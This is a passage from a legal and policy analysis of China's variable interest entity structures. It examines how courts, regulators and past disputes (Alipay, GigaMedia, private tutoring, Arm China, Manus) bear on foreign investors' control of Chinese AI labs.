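This leaves open whether a set of lawful contracts can add up to an unlawful arrangement. When Alibaba prepared to list in 2014, its Chinese counsel, the law firm Fangda, gave the opinion that the individual contracts did not violate Chinese law, but gave no such opinion on the contracts taken together.

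Defenders can also cite how regulators treat VIEs, although a regulator that clears a listing or reviews a merger does not decide whether the contracts are valid, and its clearance does not bind a court. The securities regulator, the CSRC, accepts filings from firms with VIEs and has cleared some of them to list abroad. China's antitrust guidelines for internet platforms, issued in February 2021, subject mergers involving VIEs to review, which makes sense only if the contracts give someone control.

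### What arbitrators and judges have decided

The only known decisions to void a typical set of VIE contracts come from the Shanghai branch of the China International Economic and Trade Arbitration Commission. According to Han Kun, one of its tribunals ruled in 2010 and 2011 in two related cases about the same online games company. After the partners fell out, the founder of the Chinese company argued that the contracts had let a foreign investor into a prohibited business. The tribunal held that the contracts broke the rules against foreign investment in online games and concealed an illegal purpose behind a lawful form.

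However, the games business was unusual because few other industries have a rule like Circular 13. This notice, from the publishing regulator and two other bodies, specifically forbids foreigners to control games operators through contracts or technical support. The tribunal reportedly gave the circular great weight but did not cite it, because a ministerial notice is neither a law nor an administrative regulation and cannot void a contract by itself. The awards are confidential and do not bind later tribunals or courts.

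The Supreme People's Court came closest to condemning VIEs in a dispute over bank shares, although no VIE was involved. In 1995 Chinachem, a Hong Kong investor, lent a mainland company money to buy shares in Minsheng Bank. The company promised to hold the shares for Chinachem, vote them as instructed and fill a board seat on its behalf. The interest on the loan was to equal the dividends on the shares. The two soon disagreed about who owned the shares and spent 12 years in court.

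In late 2012 the Supreme People's Court voided the agreements. It found that the mainland company was holding the shares on behalf of a foreign investor, which circumvented the limits on foreign investment in finance. The arrangement has a lot in common with a VIE: a loan, a proxy and a local owner of record. Han Kun's lawyers stress the differences:

- Chinachem's agreements stated that the mainland company held the shares on its behalf. VIE contracts treat the nominees as the real owners, who grant some of their rights to the foreign-owned subsidiary.
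- Chinachem, an offshore company, signed the agreements itself. In a VIE a Chinese company signs, namely the foreign-owned subsidiary.
- Chinachem was to receive its profit as loan interest, whereas a VIE pays fees for services.
- The parties never registered the pledge over the bank's shares.

Han Kun helps companies with VIEs to list, so it has an interest in finding differences. Most of its distinctions concern drafting, and a court that cared mainly about purpose could disregard them. Its stronger point is that Chinese judgments do not bind later courts. Courts must consider a ruling only if the Supreme People's Court publishes it as a guiding case, which it had not done with this one when Han Kun wrote.

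The court had a better chance to settle the matter in 2016. The law firm Pillsbury describes the case in *VIE Validity Still Unsure*. In 2009 Yaxing, a property developer in Changsha, sold 70% of a kindergarten and an elementary school to Ambow, the VIE of an education group with a Cayman parent. Ambow paid partly in the parent's shares, and their price fell sharply before Yaxing was free to sell them. Yaxing sued to undo the sale, arguing that China prohibits foreign investment in compulsory education and that Ambow was a front for foreigners.

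Yaxing lost, for several reasons:

- Ambow was a Chinese company because its shareholders were Chinese. It did not matter that the foreign-owned subsidiary had supplied the capital and held their proxies.
- Only laws passed by the National People's Congress or its standing committee, and regulations issued by the State Council, can void a contract. The list of restricted industries then in force came from two ministries.
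- One State Council regulation, on schools run jointly with foreigners, might have applied. The court asked the Ministry of Education, which answered that control by contract did not amount to direct involvement in running a school.
- Yaxing had known about the VIE when it signed, and there was no evidence that the sale had harmed the public interest.

The court declined to rule on the VIE contracts themselves, noting that neither side disputed them. It also urged the education authorities to supervise foreign control of schools more closely and even punish it. Some scholars and lawyers read the judgment as judicial approval of VIEs, but its text supports Pillsbury's lawyers, who disagree.

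The court's reliance on the ministry's opinion matters more for an AI lab. Another department, or the same one in another year, could give a different opinion and so lead to a different ruling. Pillsbury's lawyers wonder what the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology would say about an internet company. A court that deferred like this would be unlikely to stop Beijing from taking over a lab.

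No public ruling between 2022 and 2026 appears to have settled whether the contracts are valid. Regulators' objections in individual cases have been narrow. In 2012 the commerce ministry let Walmart take control of Yihaodian, an online shop, only if Walmart stayed out of the telecoms business that the shop ran through a VIE. The ministry gave competition as its reason and did not comment on whether the VIE was legal.

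### From the 2015 draft to the filing rules

China nearly settled the question by statute. According to Skadden's *Recent Developments in the Use of Variable Interest Entities* (2016), the commerce ministry circulated a draft foreign investment law in January 2015 that counted control by contract as foreign investment. Regulators would also have looked through the chain of companies to see who was actually in control. A VIE would have been illegal in an industry where foreign investment was prohibited, but could have been legal where it was only restricted, if Chinese investors controlled the offshore holding company.

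The ministry did not decide how to treat existing VIEs but suggested three options. A firm could declare that Chinese investors controlled it, ask the authorities to confirm this, or apply for a permit. Under the draft, authorities could order violators to stop or sell the investment, confiscate illegal income, and impose fines of 100,000 to 1 million yuan or up to 10% of the illegal investment.

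If Zhang Yiming really has more than half of the votes, ByteDance would have counted as Chinese-controlled under such a test despite its 60% foreign ownership, and its VIE could have kept a telecoms licence. A VIE that published news would still have been illegal. Tencent, with one vote per share and no majority holder, would have been harder to classify.

The National People's Congress dropped all of this from the Foreign Investment Law, which passed in March 2019 and took effect in January 2020. The law's definition covers setting up companies, acquiring shares or "similar" interests, and investing in new projects. It also covers any other form of investment that laws, administrative regulations or the State Council prescribe. The State Council could therefore bring VIEs under the law with a single rule, without a new statute. One interpretation, published on Oxford Law Blogs (2022), is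 that the omission was deliberate and meant to keep the structure ambiguous, as before.

Regulators may have kept using the control test informally. In October 2020 Shanghai's STAR Market admitted its first company with a VIE, the scooter maker Ninebot, which held a restricted type of telecoms licence. Its two Chinese founders owned 25.79% of the shares but had 63.47% of the votes. The listing took 18 months, although the exchange's limit was in principle six. Regulators did not explain the approval, so it is only a guess that the founders' votes mattered.

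Article 28 of the 2019 law, however, forbids foreign investors to invest in fields that the negative list prohibits. The ban now rests on a statute, whereas the court in *Yaxing* could dismiss the restrictions as ministerial rules. Under Article 36, the authorities can order an investor who breaks the ban to stop, dispose of the shares or assets, and restore the earlier situation, without first getting a court judgment. The remaining protection for VIEs is the uncertainty about whether control by contract is foreign investment.

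In December 2019 the Supreme People's Court (2019) told lower courts how to apply the law to investment contracts. If a contract concerns a field where foreign investment is prohibited, a court must uphold a claim that it is invalid. In a restricted field, a contract that breaks the conditions on the list is invalid unless the parties meet those conditions, or the government takes the field off the list, before the final judgment. A dispute over a VIE with a telecoms licence might therefore end in a restructuring, but one over a news business probably could not.

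These rules don't mention VIE contracts. They apply to contracts that foreign investors make when investing "directly or indirectly" in China, such as share transfers. A defender of the VIE contracts would argue that the rules don't apply because the foreign-owned subsidiary that signs them is a Chinese company, while an opponent would argue that the word "indirectly" covers them. The rules also cover only disputes between parties of equal legal status, such as two companies, so they don't govern an order from a ministry.

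Under a new note in the negative list that took effect in January 2022, a domestic enterprise in a business closed to foreign investment needs regulators' consent to list abroad, and foreign investors may not take part in managing it. A single foreign investor may hold at most 10% of its shares, and all foreign investors together at most 30%. ByteDance would far exceed these limits, and SIG's estimated 15% stake would be over the cap for a single investor.

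Winston & Strawn's *China's 2021 Negative List Increases Risks of VIE Investment* (2022) says the note "dealt a blow" to VIEs. It concedes that the listed company in a VIE structure is technically not a domestic enterprise, but relies on draft listing rules to apply the note anyway. The government suggested that it would not review the shareholdings of companies that had already listed. The CSRC later cleared listings by companies with VIEs, which does not fit the firm's more pessimistic reading very well.

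The CSRC's rules of February 2023 require Chinese companies to file with it when they list abroad, including through an offshore parent. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *China's regulations on variable interest entity structure and recent developments*, the company's Chinese lawyers must check the VIE and give an opinion on its legitimacy. The state has left the legitimacy of VIEs unsettled for more than twenty years.

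The early clearances gave investors little guidance on which VIEs the state considers acceptable. 王, 张 and colleagues (2024), in *VIE架构发行人再添通过备案案例*, counted five companies with VIEs that had been cleared by February 2024, in businesses from logistics to insurance technology, while about 38 others were still answering questions. They found no clear pattern in licence, industry, listing method or stock exchange.

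### How weak is the investors' position?

In the most pessimistic account, *China and the Rise of Law-Proof Insiders*, Fried and Kamar (2023) argue that the foreign company and securities laws governing these firms are unenforceable because the people in charge, the records and the assets are all in China. A Cayman or American court may rule for the shareholders, but it can't arrest anyone there and can seize little. Their leading example is Alibaba.

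In 2021 Fried and Kamar argued that the weakness of the VIE contracts gave Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, extra power. Ma had influence over the executives who owned the licensed companies. If those executives threatened to stop honouring the contracts, Alibaba might give in, because suing them would risk a ruling that the whole arrangement was void. Much of Ma's influence came from his control of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, which he has since given up, so the example is dated. But the argument applies to anyone with influence over the owners of the licensed companies, and the Chinese government has more influence over them than any founder.

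Robin Hui Huang, Youlu Yi and Sunny Xiyuan Li think that commentators who see no legal protection for investors overstate the uncertainty. Their paper, introduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Huang, Yi & Li on the Legality of the VIE Structure* (2026), describes China's policy as "strategic ambiguity", which they expect to last. They argue that an unsettled rule lets the state pursue both national security and foreign funding for Chinese companies. They also cite rivalry between agencies and officials who profit from having discretion. Huang has argued elsewhere that Chinese courts have generally protected the rights in these contracts.

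The two views conflict less than they seem to. Fried and Kamar focus mainly on foreign law and base their view on where people and assets are. Huang and colleagues focus on Chinese law and can point to how rarely Chinese authorities have declared a VIE unlawful. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because few disputes reach a ruling. Groups that fear losing tend to settle, so adverse decisions are rare partly because both sides want to avoid them.

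I would expect Huang and colleagues to be roughly right about a quarrel between private parties.

 

In such a dispute, a court has no obvious reason to invalidate a structure that so many firms rely on. Neither view gives investors much reassurance in a dispute with the state, because the state writes the rules and its ministries give opinions to the courts.

### What the ambiguity is worth in a takeover

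Because the law is unsettled, the Chinese government could declare a lab's VIE contracts void. For example, the State Council could classify control by contract as a form of foreign investment, after which ministries could order the investors to withdraw. A nominee shareholder could also sue to escape the contracts, with or without official encouragement, and a ministry could advise the court that they were illegal.

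The main attraction of voiding the contracts is that the government might avoid paying compensation. Article 117 of the Civil Code requires "fair and reasonable compensation" (China Daily's translation) when the state expropriates property. If a court voids the contracts, the government can present the investors' loss as the end of an illegal arrangement. Voiding them might still cost money, because Article 157 generally requires the parties to a void contract to return what they received, so the foreign-owned subsidiary could demand its loans back.

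Voiding the contracts would leave the nominees owning the licensed company, with no obligations to the offshore group. To control the company, the government would still have to buy them out or tell them what to do, which would presumably be easy. But the company might not be worth much. VIEs bring in about half of Baidu's revenue and about 12% of Alibaba's, so voiding the contracts would probably gain the state more at a lab structured like Baidu.

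The government can also benefit from the threat of invalidating the contracts without carrying it out. Researchers who compared Chinese firms with and without VIEs found that those with VIEs kept more surplus staff and donated more after natural disasters. They inferred that officials keep the law vague so that these firms will obey them. But large consumer internet firms might behave this way even without VIEs, because they are so visible. If the researchers are right, the government could press a lab into an international project more easily if the lab had a VIE, and could do so without voiding the contracts.

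### Would voiding one firm's contracts frighten investors in the others?

Many people assume that Beijing will not invalidate the contracts because hundreds of firms depend on the same kind of contract. Asian Legal Business described this as the general belief among foreign shareholders around the time of Alibaba's 2014 listing. A law firm quoted in South China Morning Post's *Chinese VIE companies* attributed the government's caution to the size and importance of the firms involved. The reasoning behind a ruling that one lab's contracts concealed an illegal purpose would also apply to Tencent's and Baidu's contracts.

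How far the doubt spread would depend on the reason given. The Shanghai awards voided typical VIE contracts, yet Alibaba still held a record-breaking share sale in New York a few years later. Investors could treat the awards as a problem limited to the games industry. The July 2021 ban on foreign capital using VIEs to control firms that tutor in school subjects also applied to a single industry. If the government wrote a similar rule for developers of frontier AI, investors in shopping or travel sites could assume they were safe, but investors in Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu could not, because all three develop AI models.

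The government could also withdraw a lab's licence or give orders to its managers without challenging the contracts. This would alarm investors too, but it would not cast doubt on the validity of every other firm's contracts. The deterrent therefore protects the contracts much better than it protects the labs.

How courts and regulators treat the contracts also depends on how much China still needs the VIE structure. Few new firms now list with one. Caixin (2026) counts 28 among 470 clearances since 2023, and only one in 2026 as of April. If new labs raise their money at home or list as mainland companies, the state loses little by scaring off investors in new VIEs.

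Among existing firms, Alibaba sold HK$80 billion of shares in August 2026, in a sale that valued the whole company at about HK$2.2 trillion. If the government voided another lab's contracts and Alibaba's share price fell by 10%, Alibaba would have to sell about 790 million shares instead of 710 million to raise the same sum. The extra shares would equal about 0.4% of the company. A government that badly wanted a lab could tolerate that cost. The cost would be much higher if foreign investors refused to buy any shares, or if lenders demanded their money back from companies that depend on their VIEs as heavily as Baidu does.

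Chinese shareholders would lose as well. ByteDance's founders and employees own shares in the same Cayman company as the foreigners, and many of the people the state would need to run a lab it had taken over hold their wealth in such shares. This part of the deterrent does not depend on new listings, and will weaken only as the labs and their staff swap offshore shares for onshore ones.

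## What happened when foreign investors lost a Chinese business before?

Foreign investors have lost Chinese businesses several times without any court or ministry declaring their VIE contracts void. Alibaba's management ended the contracts over its own payment service. A local manager at a games company ignored its contracts. The state banned profits in private tutoring. Arm China, a chip joint venture, had no VIE contracts. These cases became known because something went badly wrong, so they don't show how often such losses happen. They are more useful for showing what shareholders could do about such a loss.

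### Alipay, 2009–2011

Alibaba set up Alipay in 2004 to handle payments on its shopping sites. Two foreign companies owned most of Alibaba before it went public. Yahoo had 43% and a seat on the board, according to elEconomista's *Alibaba says Yahoo was told of Alipay deal in 2009*. SoftBank had 32.6% of the votes, according to its *Annual Report 2011*.

In June 2010 China's central bank ordered payment companies to get a licence or close by September 2011. The rules explained how Chinese-owned companies could apply, but companies with foreign investors had to wait for further rules, which would need the State Council's approval. In draft text for its prospectus, Alibaba (2014) noted that the central bank had still not issued the further rules four years later.

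Alibaba took Alipay out of the group in two stages. First, it moved Alipay's shares to a Chinese company mostly owned by Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, but kept control through contracts, which made Alipay in effect a VIE. Then, in early 2011, it ended the contracts. This left Alipay with neither a foreign owner nor a contract with one, and it received its licence in May.

Yahoo and Alibaba disagreed about when Yahoo learned of the changes at Alipay. In a statement quoted in International Business Times' *Yahoo left in dark in Alibaba's latest move*, Yahoo said that Alibaba told it and SoftBank about them only on 31 March 2011. By then, Alipay's ownership had been transferred, in August 2010, and the contracts had ended, both without the approval of Alibaba's board or shareholders. Alibaba replied that its directors had heard in July 2009 that Chinese owners held most of Alipay's shares. *Jack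 Ma*, an article on Alibaba's news site Alizila, adds that Yahoo's Jerry Yang was one of those directors.

Both accounts could be true. Shareholders lose little from a change of legal owner while the contracts are in force, so the directors may have heard about the transfer in 2009 and seen no reason to object, with the loss coming only when the contracts ended. But if Alibaba's dates are right, most of the shares moved about a year before the central bank issued its rules, so the rules can explain the end of the contracts better than they explain the first transfer.

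Yahoo's shares fell by as much as 9.8% when it disclosed the loss in May. The parties settled on 29 July 2011, four months after Yahoo says it found out. The main terms are in Yahoo's *Form 8-K* (2011):

- Alipay would pay Alibaba 49.9% of its pre-tax profit, as a fee for technology and software services.
- If Alipay went public or was sold, Alibaba would get 37.5% of its value, but no less than $2 billion and no more than $6 billion.
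- Alipay would process payments for Alibaba's shopping sites on preferential terms, under a 50-year contract that renews automatically.
- Ma and Joe Tsai, another Alibaba executive, would put up 50 million Alibaba shares as security for the payments.

In return, Yahoo and SoftBank gave up their claims, with some limits, and Alibaba's board ratified what management had done. The ratification suggests the board had not properly approved it before.

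The settlement replaced control of Alipay with a claim on its profit. Ma kept Alipay, and the payments went to Alibaba, so Yahoo and SoftBank benefited only as Alibaba shareholders. The $6 billion cap also limited that claim sharply, because Alipay would reach it at a value of just $16 billion. If Alipay had gone public at $50 billion, 37.5% would have been $18.75 billion, but Alibaba would have received only $6 billion, plus any increase the agreement allowed for a late listing.

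The parties improved the terms in August 2014, shortly before Alibaba went public. Alibaba's profit share fell from 49.9% to 37.5% but now covered all the businesses of Alipay's parent, soon renamed Ant Financial. The new terms also removed the cap and allowed Alibaba to receive up to 33% of Ant's shares if Chinese regulators approved. Alibaba received the full 33% in September 2019, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Closes Deal to Buy a Third of Ant Financial* (2019), and the profit share ended.

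More than eight years after losing Alipay, the offshore group owned a third of Alipay's parent, this time through shares. Foreign money in a payment company was evidently less objectionable than management had feared in 2011, although policy may have changed in between.

Ma and the other managers carried out the transfer. Their reason came from the state, because the central bank had given foreign-owned companies no way to apply for a license. But the rules, as Alibaba described them, did not require the new owner to be Ma, and Alibaba had an obvious interest in telling future shareholders that the move was unavoidable.

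The investors got some compensation because Alibaba had kept technology that Alipay needed, and Alibaba's shopping sites were Alipay's main customers. Ma also owned part of Alibaba and would have suffered from a long fight with its largest shareholders. The investors also had security outside China, because the pledged shares were in a Cayman company.

### GigaMedia and the company seals, 2010–2011

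GigaMedia, a games company run from Taipei and listed on Nasdaq, had much less to bargain with. Chung's *GigaMedia taps China on-line gaming by investing in T2CN* reports that it had paid $15 million for a minority stake in T2CN. GigaMedia later bought a majority of T2CN, which ran FreeStyle, a popular online sports game in China. T2CN's holding company in the British Virgin Islands owned two Chinese subsidiaries outright and controlled three licensed companies by contract.

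In July 2010 GigaMedia tried to reorganise T2CN's leadership and fell out with its chief executive, Wang Ji. According to GigaMedia's *Form 20-F* for 2010, Wang kept the companies' seals, registration certificates, licence agreements, trademark papers and other records held in their offices. GigaMedia lost control of most of T2CN's assets and could no longer obtain reliable accounts.

A Chinese company seal is a round stamp bearing the company's name. Stamping a document with it generally binds the company as a signature binds a person, according to *The Legal Implication of Corporate Seal in Chinese Corporate Practice* (2012), a post on the law blog Sinoblawg. Companies also need the seal to file changes with the registry, and GigaMedia describes seals and registration certificates as essential for banking.

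Each company also has a *legal representative*, a person named in the public register who can act for it. If the owners dismiss this person, they have to register the change on a form that carries the company's seal, which the dismissed person may still have. The owners can apply to the police for a new seal, but they need the original business licence to do so. Someone who holds both can therefore stop the owners from registering the change, while continuing to sign contracts and use the bank accounts.

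GigaMedia had this problem. It passed resolutions removing Wang but could not register them, and he remained a director of the two subsidiaries and the legal representative of the main licensed company.

GigaMedia owned the two subsidiaries through ordinary shares and still lost them together with the VIEs. An offshore group that lost only its VIE contracts would keep its shares in its foreign-owned subsidiary, but GigaMedia's experience suggests that those shares are of little use if the people who run the subsidiary stop taking orders from its owners.

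GigaMedia went to court in mainland China, Hong Kong, Singapore and the British Virgin Islands, but had not regained control of T2CN when it published its 2010 report. It wrote off $23.6 million. In late 2011, well over a year after the dispute began, it gave up and sold T2CN.

The sale price is not public. GigaMedia (2012) reports combined gains of about $13.0 million from selling T2CN and some securities. The company had already written T2CN down to zero, so it probably recovered at most about 55% of the $23.6 million, and possibly far less.

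GigaMedia also tried to start again in December 2010 by setting up a new VIE, Shanghai JIDI, with new contracts and a properly registered share pledge. According to GigaMedia's accounts, Shanghai JIDI had its own internet and publishing licences, but in 2011 it earned $29,000 and lost $2.1 million. Lawyers could reproduce the structure within months, but the players, games and staff were still at T2CN. GigaMedia told shareholders the following year that it had also tightened its rules on who keeps the seals.

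### Private tutoring, 2021

Wang and Ma were private individuals, but the state itself ended the tutoring business. TAL, New Oriental and Gaotu were Cayman companies listed in New York, and they ran much of their tutoring through VIEs. Their shareholders included foreign funds and the Chinese founders.

On 24 July 2021 the central offices of the Communist Party and the State Council published a policy on homework and tutoring. Firms that tutored children in school subjects during the nine years of compulsory education had to register as non-profit organisations, could not raise money on the stock market, and could not teach at weekends or in school holidays. The policy also barred foreign investors from owning any part of these firms, whether through acquisitions, franchises or VIEs, and required firms already breaking this rule to comply.

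Investors had seen a leaked copy the day before. On 23 July TAL's shares fell by about 71%, Gaotu's by about 63% and New Oriental's by about 54%. The full decline was larger, because all three shares had already been dropping for months on rumours of a crackdown. By the end of 2021 the companies had stopped tutoring these pupils in school subjects.

The non-profit rule did more harm than the ban on VIEs, although the ban attracted a lot of attention from foreign investors. If the government had banned only foreign capital, the companies could have tried to sell the tutoring business to Chinese buyers, but nobody would pay much for a business that is not allowed to make a profit. The founders also lost fortunes, and the prospect of their losses did not stop the government.

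China is not known to have compensated any of the shareholders. Some sued in the United States, but they had to argue that a company had misled them about the coming rules. Any payment would come from the company or its insurers, and the remaining shareholders would bear part of the cost. It is unconfirmed whether any of these suits led to a payment.

The shareholders kept their shares, and the companies kept their cash and their other businesses. New Oriental expanded in other kinds of classes and in livestream sales, and its revenue in the year to May 2024 was slightly higher than in the year before the ban. Shareholders who held on recovered some value from this later business, though many others had sold at a small fraction of the earlier price.

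Tutoring is the only one of the four cases in which the state acted directly against the business. The state did not need a court ruling or the company seals, and the policy document was not a statute. But the government wanted to reduce tutoring, and New Oriental's founder said the company had dismissed 60,000 people. A government taking over an AI lab would want the staff to keep working, which is harder to achieve by decree.

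### Arm China, 2020–2022

Arm, the British chip designer that SoftBank owned at the time, sold a majority of its Chinese business to investors in 2018, according to ITPro's *Arm finally ousts China CEO to clear way for IPO*. The business became Arm China, an ordinary joint venture in which foreign and Chinese investors held real shares. It sells licences for Arm's designs in China and develops designs of its own.

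In June 2020 the board voted to remove the chief executive, Allen Wu, after an investigation found undisclosed conflicts of interest. TechNode (2022) reports that Wu refused to leave, took control of the company seal and effectively kept running the business. Wu maintained that Arm had known about the investment fund that was the main subject of the complaint.

Wu then fired the executive who was meant to take over. The board reinstated this executive and two others Wu had fired, and Arm China sued all three, according to Data Center Dynamics. Arm China also began research outside Arm's usual field. The dispute made audits difficult, which was a serious problem for SoftBank because it wanted first to sell Arm and later to list it.

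The owners' votes made little difference for almost two years because Wu still had the seal and the registration. Arm, SoftBank and HOPU, a Chinese investment firm, together held most of the shares, directly or indirectly. They didn't rely on VIE contracts, which a court might refuse to enforce, and Arm and SoftBank had HOPU's support as a Chinese partner.

The deadlock ended in April 2022, when the Shenzhen authorities registered Liu Renchen as the new legal representative. They also issued Liu a new seal and business licence, according to an Arm spokesperson quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Arm Retakes Control of China Operation, Erratic CEO Replaced*. GigaMedia had never managed to get officials to take this step.

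It is unclear why Shenzhen acted then and not in 2020. Pan writes in the South China Morning Post that the Chinese government apparently helped, and notes that Liu sat on Shenzhen's political advisory committee. Liu shared the top job with Eric Chen, a manager at SoftBank's investment unit. In its announcement, Arm (2022) stressed that Arm China would remain an independent company with mostly Chinese owners. The foreign shareholders seem to have regained control partly by choosing someone the local authorities trusted.

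*Battle for Control of Arm's China JV Rages On* (Li, 2022) reports Wu's claim that the appointments were invalid because the board had not ratified them. TechStory, a weak source, mentions a letter backing Wu, supposedly signed by 430 employees, but the number is unconfirmed. Even with a new seal, the owners had to win over at least part of the staff. They apparently succeeded well enough for Arm to go public in September 2023.

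### Did the shareholders ever stop a loss?

Foreign shareholders did not prevent the loss in any of the four cases. The owners of Arm China reversed it after almost two years, with help from the local authorities. Alibaba's shareholders negotiated a good price. GigaMedia got some money for a business it could no longer run, and the tutoring companies' shareholders were left with what remained of the companies after the ban.

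| Case | What the investors held | Who acted | How long it took | What they recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alipay | Most of Alibaba, which owned Alipay and later controlled it by contract | Founder and managers, citing a licensing rule | Four months from notice to settlement; over eight years until Alibaba had shares in Ant | A profit share, then 33% of Ant, both through Alibaba |
| GigaMedia | A majority of T2CN, with two subsidiaries and three VIEs | Local manager | About a year and a half | A sale at an unpublished price, probably at most $13 million |
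| Tutoring | Shares in Cayman companies with VIEs | The state | One day for the main fall in prices; about five months to close the business | No known compensation from the state; shares in smaller companies |
| Arm China | Most of the votes in a joint venture, together with Chinese partners | Dismissed chief executive | Almost two years | Control of the company |

ChinaCast was an education company listed in the United States. After the legal owners of its VIE lost their positions in the group, they took the financial seals, withdrew most of the company's cash and transferred the VIE to an outsider. Nasdaq then delisted the shares.

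Whether investors held shares or VIE contracts explains little of the difference between the outcomes. GigaMedia lost companies it owned outright, and the owners of Arm China could not enforce an ordinary board vote. A dismissed manager who held the company seal was about as hard to remove under either arrangement. VIE contracts presumably did make things worse at Alibaba, because managers could end them without a sale, which would have brought in money and needed shareholders' signatures.

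Two other things seem to have mattered more. The first is whether the Chinese authorities would register the owners' decisions. Shenzhen eventually did so for Arm China, but GigaMedia never got its decisions registered. If the state itself were taking over a lab, it would also control the registry, so the foreign shareholders would lose their only proven way of regaining control.

The other factor is what the person taking the business still needed from the investors. Ma needed Alibaba's technology and customers, and had his own shares to protect. Wang apparently needed nothing that GigaMedia could withhold. A government's position would probably be closer to Wang's than to Ma's, unless it wanted the lab's overseas business to continue or wanted foreigners to buy more shares in Chinese companies. Four cases are too few to prove any of this, but all four are consistent with it.

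### If the business were an AI lab

The holder of an AI lab's seal could pay salaries, rent computers, license the models and sell the company's property, but could not make the researchers stay. FreeStyle could keep earning money after a change of control as long as the servers ran and the game licence was valid, whereas a lab that loses its best people may still have a good model but will struggle to build the next one.

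This makes a lab harder for anyone to take over than a payment service or a games company. The state could stop researchers from leaving the country, but the researchers could still move to another Chinese lab or put less effort into their work. A manager who holds the company seal faces the same problem, unless the staff are loyal to the manager, as some at Arm China apparently were to Wu. In that case, the owners risk being left with a company without its staff.

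Foreign shareholders have some indirect protection because researchers often own the same offshore shares. ByteDance's employees hold a stake worth roughly $80 billion at the valuation of the November 2026 buyback, and a takeover that made it worthless would give them a reason to leave.

The government could avoid the problem by compensating only the employees, for example with cash or shares in a new Chinese company. The foreign investors would then lose their most useful allies. I expect the government would try this, since it would cost far less than paying everyone.

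Technology would also give the investors less leverage than it gave Alibaba in 2011. After Alipay left Alibaba, it still needed a licence and continuing software services from its former owner. Anyone with a copy of an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run it without the owner's help. Investors would have more leverage if the lab depended on computers outside China that an overseas company in the group owned or rented.

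A long dispute would also do more harm to an AI lab than it did to Alipay or Arm China. Alipay kept its users and grew while its owners argued about money, and Arm China could keep selling licences for Arm's designs. A lab that could not sign a contract for new computers for almost two years would fall far behind its competitors, and it might be worth little by the time the shareholders won it back. An investor who expects this has good reason to accept a modest payment early, and a government that wants a working lab has some reason to offer one.

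## How is Beijing moving AI labs out of offshore ownership?

In 2026, the Chinese government made demands that foreign shareholders in AI companies might have refused. Meta had to give up Manus, a Chinese-founded AI company it had bought in Singapore. Moonshot and StepFun came under pressure to dissolve their Cayman structures before listing in Hong Kong. Dissolving the structures required their investors' cooperation. The government is not known to have taken over an AI lab that year, so the shareholders' response to these demands is the best recent evidence of how much an offshore structure obstructs the state.

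### Manus leaves China

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that browses the web, writes reports and carries out other tasks. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, a legal analysis, traces the product to a Beijing company founded in April 2022. That company's engineers reportedly built the early version. The founder, Xiao Hong, still owned 28% of the Beijing company in early 2025. A Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte., joined the group around 2023. A Cayman company may have owned the Singapore one, but this is unconfirmed.

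Manus launched its agent in March 2025. Within about two months, the Silicon Valley venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company, and one of Benchmark's partners joined the board. Critics in the United States objected to American money going to a Chinese competitor. According to the law firm Withers' article *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026), Manus began to restructure shortly afterwards. It moved its headquarters and senior researchers to Singapore, dismissed staff in China and reportedly blocked Chinese visitors from its website. Withers' lawyers think Manus very likely transferred its intellectual property there too.

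By December 2025 Manus was, on paper, a Singaporean company, with 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco and no main office in China. On 29 December it announced that it was joining Meta. The companies never disclosed the purchase price, which press estimates put at $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Meta promised to end all Chinese ownership and close Manus's remaining business in China.

China's commerce ministry announced on 8 January 2026 that it would examine the purchase under its rules, including those on technology exports, outbound investment and data transfers. In March the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had interviewed two Manus executives and advised them not to leave China for the time being. The newspaper described this as guidance rather than a formal exit ban, and the ministry later said it was not aware of the matter.

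On 27 April the NDRC office that conducts security reviews of foreign investment prohibited the foreign acquisition of "the Manus project" and ordered the parties to unwind it. The office's announcement cited only "relevant laws and regulations" as the reason (Cheng, *China blocks foreign acquisition of Manus project*, 2026). Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) calls the order the first publicly confirmed use of the review to unwind a cross-border AI deal.

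### The security review

The office acted under NDRC's *Measures for Security Review of Foreign Investments* (2020), which have been in force since January 2021. Foreign investors must declare a deal in advance if it would give them actual control of a Chinese business in a field that matters to national security, such as key technologies or important internet services. The office has 15 working days to decide whether to review the deal, 30 for an ordinary review and 60 for a special one. Without extensions, the whole process can take 105 working days, or about five months.

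If the office prohibits a deal that has already gone through, the investor must dispose of the shares or assets by a deadline and restore the situation before the deal. The Foreign Investment Law makes the decision final, so the investor can neither sue nor ask for an administrative review.

The penalties for not declaring a deal are mild. The office first orders the investor to declare it, and orders a sale only if the investor refuses. Investors who don't comply also get a bad mark in the state's credit records. According to Withers, most foreign investors and their advisers therefore saw little benefit in declaring deals, and nobody declared the Manus purchase in advance. Investors presumably have more reason to declare deals now.

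It is less clear how a rule about investment in China could cover the sale of a company in Singapore. The measures apply to investment made "directly or indirectly", and Chambers suggests that the office relied on "indirectly". On this reading, the office treated the Beijing research, the move abroad and the sale to Meta as one continuous matter, which would explain why it referred to a "project" rather than to shares in a named company. Chambers acknowledges that this is a reconstruction, since the published decision does not set out a test.

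The security review is the only confirmed basis for the order. Withers also lists controls on technology exports and data transfers among the "red lines" that commentators consider decisive, but the commerce ministry named these only as subjects it would assess, and no authority has announced that Manus violated the controls.

The same measures could probably reach a VIE, although nobody is known to have used them that way. They cover investment by "other means" as well as share purchases. They also count an investor as having control if it can exercise major influence over a company's decisions, staff, finances or technology, which is roughly what VIE contracts are meant to provide. The NDRC could therefore order a foreign investor out of a VIE without first deciding whether the contracts are valid. The measures set no time limit for reviewing a completed deal and contain nothing about compensation.

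The measures are much harder to apply to a small shareholder. SIG owns perhaps 15% of ByteDance, whose founder reportedly has most of the votes, so the NDRC would have to interpret "major influence" very broadly to make SIG sell. Many of the investments in ByteDance were also made before 2021, and it is unclear whether the measures apply to those.

### How Meta gave Manus back

Meta complied with the Chinese order even though it had announced the purchase four months earlier and Chinese administrative orders do not bind courts in Singapore or the United States.

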